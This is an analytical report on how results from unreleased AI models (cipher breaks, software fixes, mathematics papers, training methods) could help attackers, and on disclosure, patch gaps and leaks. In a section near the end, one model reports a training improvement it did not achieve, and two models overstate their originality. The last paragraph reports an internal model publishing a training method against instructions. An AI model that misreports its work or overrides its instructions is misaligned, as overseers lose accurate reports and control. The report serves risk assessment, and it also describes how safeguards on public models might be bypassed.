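*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 191 tasks based on real cryptographic schemes, mostly from four NIST competitions. Designers can use it to test new schemes, and anyone training a model to break ciphers can use it to measure progress. Its results also suggest that unreleased models may not be far ahead in this field. The five models tested, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-priced range, independently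 found a previously unreported attack that recovers the whole key of a cipher called SpoC. When a model that customers can use, such as Sonnet 5, finds the same attack, publishing it gives criminals little or no lead time.

Anthropic also announced several attacks without explaining how they work. The most striking is on LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. Mythos Preview can recover a key from 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published attack needed about 2^86 operations. Anthropic said it was withholding the details because it still had to fully understand the results, and did not cite safety. The announcement alone may prompt other cryptographers to look for the attack.

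### Disclosure and the lack of harm

Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, the security practice of warning those responsible before the public, on an agreed schedule. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publication, and they reviewed the work. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies of the research to the US government and industry partners. It announced the HAWK attack on NIST's mailing list when it released the papers.

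About 17 hours later, the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. They confirmed the attack and said that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the size of the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Because the designers had known about the attack since June, the 17 hours overstate how fast defenders can react.

The publication did little harm mainly because nobody was using HAWK. There were no real signatures to forge and no devices to update, and NIST still had eight other candidates. NIST runs these competitions in public so that people can find such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme.

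HAWK might not have lasted much longer anyway. Mythos Preview built its attack largely from published tools, and other researchers were working on the same problem. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack that would be much faster than Anthropic's on large keys if four unproved assumptions about numbers are true. Even if HAWK had been in use, Anthropic's paper might have provided only a short lead.

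Anthropic left open the question of what researchers should do when a model breaks a system that people rely on. It said the answer needs input from academia, government and industry, and that it hoped the two papers would start a discussion.

The HAWK procedure would be hard to repeat for a cipher like AES. Anthropic could contact HAWK's ten designers, who could withdraw the scheme. A huge number of manufacturers use AES in their products, and all of them would have to replace it. Warning enough people to organise this would probably also leak news of the attack. Replacing the cipher wouldn't protect old messages either, because an attacker who had recorded the encrypted traffic could decrypt it later. Governments given advance notice could use the attack themselves, since intelligence agencies also break ciphers. Biologists have faced a similar choice over publishing research on dangerous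 pathogens.

A break of this kind is more likely in public-key cryptography, which includes signature schemes like HAWK, than in AES. Public-key schemes rely on neatly structured mathematical problems, and few people have studied the newer schemes for long. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which leaves less structure to exploit. The world is already replacing its public-key schemes because of quantum computers. A weakness that an AI model finds now, while standards agencies are still choosing the replacements, will do much less damage than one found after billions of devices have switched to them.

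### OpenAI's mathematics papers

The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 are a more typical sample of what unreleased models produce, because OpenAI gave its model open problems from across mathematics, whereas Anthropic had set out to find attacks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) lists geometry, computer science and algebra among the fields.

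Very few of these papers are likely to help anyone do harm. A theorem in geometry, for example, usually has no practical use. The most likely exceptions are results about the problems whose difficulty cryptography depends on. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August was in lattice cryptography. OpenAI chose those ten itself, so they are a poor sample, but at the same rate about 37 of October's 372 groups of results would merit review by a security expert. The true number could easily be much lower, and even a result about lattices is usually far from a working attack.

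It is unclear how carefully OpenAI looked for dangerous results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in the accompanying README file that some results without computer-checked proofs might contain errors, but that warning is about correctness, not misuse. OpenAI published results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it had set. The model probably failed to solve most of the rest, but outsiders can't distinguish those failures from any solutions OpenAI withheld as dangerous.

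The scale of the release makes careful review difficult. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Checking the AES attack took two researchers a month. At that rate, checking every group of results would take one person about 60 years. Computer-checked proofs make the mathematics much quicker to verify, but they don't show how someone might use a theorem. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day of posting them because they contained errors, but anyone could have downloaded copies by then.

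## Software fixes that reveal the flaws they repair

Nobody was using HAWK, but AI models also find flaws in browsers, operating systems and web servers that billions of people rely on. Programmers respond by writing a fix, or patch. A patch is a defensive output, but it can also help attackers. It changes the faulty part of a program and leaves most of the rest unchanged, so someone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was and try to work out how to exploit it.

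A software update protects only the machines it is installed on. Until a machine's owner installs it, an attacker can still break in with an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw that the update fixes. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day when it is publicly known and a fix exists, but some machines do not have the fix yet. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the affected machines.

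Defenders used to have some time to install a fix, because working backwards from one took scarce experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives some examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw from 2023, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

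### Disclosure under Project Glasswing

The organisations that use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing now publish many fixes for flaws that the model found. By late May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

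Anthropic follows the software industry's usual timetable for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it. If the maintainers release a fix sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the release, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic followed this timetable for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anthropic announced that the maintainers had fixed the flaw, but held back the technical analysis for some weeks.

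During the 45-day wait, the written explanation of a flaw stays private, but the fix is already public. This was a sensible compromise when few people could reconstruct the explanation from the fix. If a model can reconstruct it in an hour, the wait only delays attackers who don't have such a model.

Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. These fixes are harder to notice among thousands of ordinary changes, but Anthropic uses Claude to look for them when it counts how many of its reports have led to fixes, and an attacker could run the same kind of search. Administrators may also put off installing an update if they don't know that it fixes a security flaw.

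### Counting the flaws and the fixes

Published counts of what Anthropic's models have found and fixed range from about two hundred to 129,000, mostly because the counts cover different things.

By May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of those the model rated as serious and judged 90.6% of them to be real. Someone then has to report each real flaw to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers and have to write the fix. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

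VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and attacks on them, has followed this process through Anthropic's public ledger. Patrick Garrity, one of its researchers, found in September that the ledger listed 2,736 of the 26,153 candidates at the time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that two months later there were 37,966 candidates and 7,349 ledger entries, but only 15 more fixes. Of those entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the other 5,276, maintainers had received but not fixed 4,866, Anthropic had yet to send 193, and 217 were fixed.

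The 217 fixes are about 4% of the reports that maintainers had received. They are about 0.6% of all the candidates, but nobody had reviewed most of those, so 4% is the fairer figure. Even that is low, partly because Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, leaving those maintainers to check them.

Even the number of fixes is uncertain. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, about twice the number in its ledger. Garrity could not reconcile the two and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully.

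The figure of 129,000 comes from a different group of flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least that many verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based the number on a survey of some of its partners. It separately counted about 5,500 flaws that it had found itself in open-source software by October. A partner can repair a flaw in its own product without recording it publicly, so VulnCheck could not count these flaws, and outsiders cannot check the larger figure.

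| Number | Period or date (2026) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | April to July | Verified flaws, from a survey of some Glasswing partners |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Candidate flaws in open-source software, mostly unreviewed |
| 5,500 | April to October | Verified flaws in open-source software |
| 5,083 | November | Reports that open-source maintainers had received, without duplicates and withdrawals |
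| 421 | September | Open-source fixes on Anthropic's dashboard |
| 202, then 217 | September, then November | Open-source fixes in Anthropic's ledger |

Attackers who depend on published fixes learn nothing from flaws on a private list. The open-source search has so far produced only a few hundred published fixes, although thousands more could follow from the backlog. The partners have probably published far more. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release, and Microsoft expects the number of fixes it releases to keep growing.

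Many of these fixes would be of little use to a criminal. Among the ledger's findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, reviewed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six others, all of low severity.

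### Anthropic's experiment with recent fixes

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly AI models could turn fixes into exploits. They tested Mythos Preview and several public Claude models, with the public models' safeguards switched off, on 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for Windows.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. All 18 fixes were to the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each fix, the model received the code change and copies of the software from before and after it. The model had neither internet access nor the original report of the flaw. It first had to crash the old version in a way that did not crash the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to build an exploit that could read a secret file when run against the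 old version but not the new one.

Mythos Preview produced the crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and a working exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best public model, produced 11 crashes and two exploits. Opus 4.5, an older model, produced only two crashes.

Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs. All 21 flaws let someone with limited rights on a computer take full control of it. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them and took full control with eight. The eight exploits cost $15,700 at customer prices, or about $2,000 each. None of the public models built a complete Windows exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

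Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which administrators can use to decide what to update first. It had rated exploitation unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and took full control with one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Administrators who leave such flaws until last may give attackers the most time to use flaws that AI has made easier to exploit.

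The timing of the Firefox fixes is the most worrying result. Mozilla develops its browser in public, so a fix is visible in the source code before users can install it. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have the first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing and all eight within a day. For the flaw that the model exploited first, Mozilla released the repaired browser 18 days after the fix appeared. The median for all 18 fixes was 19 days.

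Microsoft releases its fixes and updates together, which avoids that delay. But companies usually install updates in stages, in case an update breaks something. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's computers, and they do not have to restart until day 11.

These timelines are reconstructions. Xiao and colleagues used Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days and attacked only test systems. They also tested one component of Firefox on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the target computer. A real attack also involves finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, which the study did not measure.

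Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise could now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their results don't quite support that. The Windows exploits cost more than $15,000 in total, the Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and security researchers designed the setup, with no novices taking part. Still, even if a criminal needed ten times as long, the Firefox exploits would be ready two weeks before the typical update.

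### Why the attacker's own model matters

A fix shows an attacker where to look, but building the exploit still takes a skilled person or a capable model. The published HAWK code, by contrast, needed no further work. The eight Windows exploits show what someone with both the fixes and Mythos Preview could do, but criminals do not have Mythos Preview.

Criminals may have a weaker model. In October Anthropic tested the safeguards on Opus 5.5, a newer, publicly available model, with 50 cybersecurity tasks. For users without special permission, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt, The Hacker News reported. A criminal would have to get round such safeguards, obtain special permission dishonestly or use an open-weight model.

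The output route and the access route therefore multiply each other. The unreleased model increases the number of fixes, and the attacker's own model determines how many of them the attacker can use:

exploits available to an attacker = fixes made public × share the attacker can exploit

Firefox gives a rough illustration. With Opus 4.6, Mozilla found at most 27 flaws in version 148. In the June study, the same model could exploit one fix in 18, so an attacker using it might have got one or two exploits from those repairs. Version 150 had 271 fixes, and at Mythos Preview's rate of eight in 18, an attacker would get about 120 exploits. The number of fixes has grown tenfold and the attacker's success rate eightfold, so the total has grown eightyfold. An attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would get about 30. These totals could be far off because the study's 18 fixes all came from one component and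 don't represent Firefox as a whole, but the two increases would still multiply if the numbers were different.

Harm would grow more slowly than the number of exploits. A criminal needs only one exploit that works on a given machine, so the hundredth for the same browser adds little harm. Extra exploits matter more when they affect different products, and Glasswing's partners maintain many products.

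Keeping Mythos Preview internal lowers the share of fixes that attackers can exploit, but only until they get a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic expected other companies to develop one soon. Attackers can then go through years of old fixes and look for machines whose owners never installed them. Xiao and colleagues worry most about industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household gadgets, which are often slow or difficult to update.

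### What attackers have done so far

Few of the flaws found with AI's help have led to known attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found this way, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, wrote that this was about the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity later counted 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and found attacks on two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file-sharing program Rejetto.

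These rates will probably rise somewhat, because attackers had not had long to use the newer flaws. The median time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed, especially when the attacker is a spy.

By the summer, the growing number of published flaws had not led to many more attacks, though it still could if attackers exploited the same percentage of them. Attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as before, even though researchers were publishing more. Garrity concluded that AI was, for the time being, more likely to help defenders than attackers. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which examined similar statistics in September, concluded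 that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

Attackers may have learned of a flaw by studying the fix, reading a published explanation, buying an exploit or finding the flaw themselves, and the exploitation rate counts all of these cases together. The low rate therefore limits how much harm fixes can have caused through this set of flaws, but it does not show what share of that harm came from fixes.

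### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) described a race to finish the fixes while details leaked and attempted attacks surged.

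The first flaw was partly known before any AI model found it. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of it while fixing another problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could find a practical way to attack it, and the security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. Work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack.

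Calif's discovery seems to have needed only a public model. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm had help from GPT-5.6 Sol and described its tools as generally available models with nothing special added. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the OpenAI programme behind the audit as one that opened up restricted cybersecurity models, but Calif may not have used them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* also classes Sol as a general-purpose model, separate from the models OpenAI trains specially for security work. The PHP Foundation had scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it does not credit that scan with the discovery.

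OpenAI staff reported the same underlying error on the same day as Calif, and may have used a model unavailable to outsiders. The case is therefore weak evidence about unreleased models, but better evidence about what happens when a fix for a serious flaw becomes public early.

The two flaws stayed secret for more than two months, but that secrecy broke down within two days. On 20 October their official reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working on several targets, revealing more details, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation believed the video sped up other people's attempts to build exploits. The foundation brought the announcement forward by a day.

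The fix then leaked before the agreed release time. PHP's maintainers release source code, which other organisations turn into installable software, so they had given distributors the fix in advance. One distributor, Chainguard, published repaired software more than six hours early. Its customers could update, but everyone else had to wait. The PHP Foundation complained, "Any attacker could now study the fix in binary form," meaning that someone could compare the compiled programs without the source code.

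Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing to reports that exploits already existed. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. Volker Dusch, who worked on the repair, told Barnes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026) that several of the attacks people were showing online worked only on specially modified copies of PHP. But if criminals had been using the flaws, waiting six hours would have left Chainguard's customers exposed for no benefit. Distributors have to decide quickly, and with poor information, whether to release early.

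Someone tried to use the flaws before the fix or the leaks. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that activity became widespread soon after the fix came out. Whoever made the early attempts may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from one of the many people who had known since August.

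CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), a report from a company that blocks attacks on websites, recorded attempts to exploit the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. It found no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. PHP's maintainers had also worked in advance with companies that filter web traffic, so they could block attacks on servers that had not yet installed the fix. CrowdSec's filter was running nearly four hours before the fix came out.

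On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited PHP2Shell, although Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the extent was unclear. In the most serious case reported that month, attackers with suspected links to China took control of 25 servers and entered a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). They used an exploit made with help from AI. It is unknown whether they started from the fix, the video or their own research.

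The danger also continued after the October release. About 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses identified as running PHP were on versions too old to receive ordinary updates, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. In November PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of them was a gap in the October fix. An incomplete fix is especially useful to an attacker because it points to a part of the program that is still flawed, and people who have installed the update think they are safe.

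### Flaws that others would have found

A flaw exists before a model finds it, and until someone fixes it, anyone who finds it can attack any machine that runs the software. So the fact that fixes can reveal flaws doesn't mean companies should find fewer flaws or hold back fixes.

Other people often find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. In the PHP case, Calif and OpenAI reported the same error on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it 13 days later. As more people search with similar models, the first finder's silence is less likely to keep a flaw secret.

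Many attackers also don't wait for a fix. Of nearly 500 flaws that VulnCheck recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. In most of these cases the first attackers probably learned little from the fix, though it may have helped later ones.

Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to more people, but it also steadily reduces the number of machines they can attack. For software that updates itself, the benefit almost always outweighs the risk, and companies can reduce the risk by shortening the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla, for example, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If nobody will ever update a hospital scanner, publishing a fix for it only helps attackers, and the owner's best protection is to keep the scanner off the internet.

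Holding findings back is also risky because someone could steal them. By November, Anthropic had more than 30,000 candidate flaws that were not in its ledger. Many are probably mistakes or duplicates, but a thief who copied the list would have thousands of leads to unfixed flaws.

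## Improvements to AI training methods that others can copy

Whoever learns a better way of training AI models can apply it to every model they train afterwards, so it stays useful for longer than a software fix, which is useful to attackers only until people install it. Unreleased models now do part of the research behind such improvements, so someone without access to these models could still use their work to build a stronger model of their own.

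*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides algorithmic insights into three groups. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It includes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and better ways of cleaning the text. The second concerns post-training, which turns the resulting "base model" into a useful assistant. The third covers ways to make a finished model cheaper to run or to get better answers out of it, for instance by having it reason step by step. The report does not count computers, raw data or trained models as insights.

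### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, and a thief has to copy a very large file. A training insight is harder to protect because it may fit in a few lines of pseudocode and usually exists in several places at once, including the company's code, design documents, slides for managers and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Experts whom RAND consulted said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

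Some insights are too large to memorise, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are revealed by the product itself. Once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company's most important secrets may be small enough to memorise.

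Someone who learns a training insight can use it on one generation of models after another, although, unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give them a model they can run straight away. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Anyone who had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained from then on much more useful.

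### How training methods leak

RAND's researchers consulted twenty experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They interviewed some of the experts afterwards and searched the literature for past cases of espionage and leaks. The researchers listed 44 ways someone could obtain an insight without permission, a list they describe as incomplete. Most came from RAND's earlier study of stolen model weights, but six are new, including drawing an employee into conversation, hiring or questioning former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

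The experts judged whether each method was feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a major state spending up to $1 billion. They judged that even the amateur could feasibly use exposed passwords, exploit badly configured systems, trick staff, exploit former employees, and tamper with the open-source software that AI companies build on. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. When the experts ranked categories of methods, they put human sources first, and they worried particularly about employees who unintentionally reveal too much at conferences or parties.

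The ratings are opinions. Each expert answered only yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of the experts thought a method could work. It doesn't measure how often the method would work. The workshop also took place more than a year before the events of late 2026. The report does already mention the risk that an internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to see it, and that risk has probably grown since the workshop.

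Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five levels of security, each meant to stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security practice |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Industry best practice, with little effect on daily work |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal classification of secrets, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
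| 4 | About 100 specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists with state support, several years and up to $1 billion | Stricter versions of the same measures, perhaps with government help |

The main principle from level 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, meaning each employee learns only the secrets their job requires. This hampers a research company, because researchers get ideas from one another's work. According to the paper, leading companies could probably reach level 3 without fundamentally changing how they operate, but levels 4 and 5 would require such changes.

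The RAND framework covers theft and leaks, and makes no recommendation about which insights a company should publish. None of its 44 methods is necessary if the company publishes the insight in a paper.

### What an insight is worth in months

AI developers find new ways to save computing power all the time, so an insight that leaks today is one that others might have matched later. This makes it possible to express its value as lead time. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every H months. After t months, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/H). An insight that makes training m times as efficient achieves the same saving at once, and setting 2^(t/H) equal to m gives:

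months saved = H × log₂(m)

The RAND report cites an estimate that the efficiency of language model training doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, an insight that doubles efficiency is equivalent to about eight months of progress, and one that improves it by 30% is equivalent to about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists two similar estimates of the doubling time: six months, from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months, from a study of AI prices.

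Progress may have become much faster since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

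If methods were also improving 7.1 times as fast, H would be little more than a month. A doubling of efficiency would then save a competitor about five weeks, and a 30% gain would save less than two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more moderate estimate from METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Halving H to four months is a rough way to represent this.

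| H | Doubling of efficiency | 30% gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (historical) | 8 months | 3 months | 27 months |
| 4 months (twice as fast) | 4 months | 1.5 months | 13 months |
| 1.1 months (7.1 times as fast) | 1.1 months | 0.4 months | 3.7 months |

The bottom row is almost certainly too extreme. Loss falls when a company uses more computing power, better data or better methods, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these causes. The slow period before February 2026 also makes the later one look faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the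 philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test data are limited.

Pretraining loss also misses a large part of AI progress. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the gain in capability came from post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and made the same point about loss.

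Using a leading company's H has a more basic problem. The formula estimates how long the recipient would otherwise have waited, so H should reflect how fast methods improve for the recipient. A rival laboratory may keep up with the leader, but a small group that relies on published research may not, especially if the leading companies publish less. A company with an H of four months becomes eight times as efficient in a year. If it keeps all those improvements secret and public methods still have an H of eight months, the full set would save an outsider two years. Faster progress inside companies therefore makes each insight less valuable to their closest rivals, but could make a large leak more valuable to everyone else.

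### Cheaper training and a higher frontier

An insight about training can let people get an existing capability for less money, or let the best-funded developers build a model more capable than any so far. It often does both.

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and training a slightly better model now costs about $73, according to an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). Some of the saving comes from better chips. GPT-2 is harmless by current standards, but the cost of training a dangerous model could fall in the same way.

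Most criminals could not afford to train a frontier model with or without the insight, so the cost of an existing capability matters more to them. Suppose that a model able to help with a serious attack costs $10 million to train, and a group has $1 million. If H is eight months and chip prices do not change, the group has to wait about 27 months before it can afford to train the model. A leaked insight that doubles efficiency cuts the wait to about 19 months. The group only needs a model capable enough to be useful for the attack, not one that matches those of the leading companies.

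*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about fine-tuning, which means giving a trained model further training for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, and insights keep making it cheaper. A method called LoRA cut the number of parameters that had to be trained in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, with roughly the same results. A later method cut the memory needed 15-fold by combining LoRA with a more compact way of storing numbers.

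Chan and colleagues give the example of small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of getting expert coaching from a model, so the attack becomes worth attempting for some groups that would otherwise have given up, even though their motivation hasn't changed. States can also use cheaper models to monitor and deter such groups. Chan and colleagues conclude that the net effect is probably more attempts, though they allow that better defences could still reduce the total harm. They also say that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical weapons, so their argument is about later models.

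Newer data suggest that small groups can benefit from a lot of progress without paying for pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. These models' general capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). Most of this improvement presumably came from post-training, which a group with a modest budget could copy.

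The frontier matters more for misuse by states and other organisations with large amounts of computing power. It eventually matters for misuse by everyone else too, because a capability has to exist before it can become cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) warns that automating AI research could speed up the arrival of models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

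### Whether AI models invent new training methods

This matters for unreleased models only if they produce insights sooner than people would have found them otherwise. In the best direct test so far, the models did not do well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training method. The standard for comparison was a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

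GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both described their methods as more original than they were. A company that relied on such reports would have to check every one, as Anthropic's researchers did with the AES attack.

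Epoch AI also tested models that had already learned the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, apparently from memory, but its version still performed worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after some disappointing experiments.

The experiment covers one method in one area and compares the models with a successful human result. Most human researchers given the same task and budget would probably fail too. The models were all available to customers, and they worked alone. An unreleased model at an AI company may be stronger, has far more computing power and works with researchers who can discard its bad ideas early.

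The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible, and its organisers publish every record with its code. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran AI agents on one version of the contest. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to invent new ones and needed new human records to keep improving.

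In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that one of its internal models had posted a training improvement to a public repository against instructions. Six later NanoGPT records cite the improvement, including one produced by Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. This is the clearest known case of an unreleased model's training method spreading to outsiders, who built on it without needing the model or any help from OpenAI.

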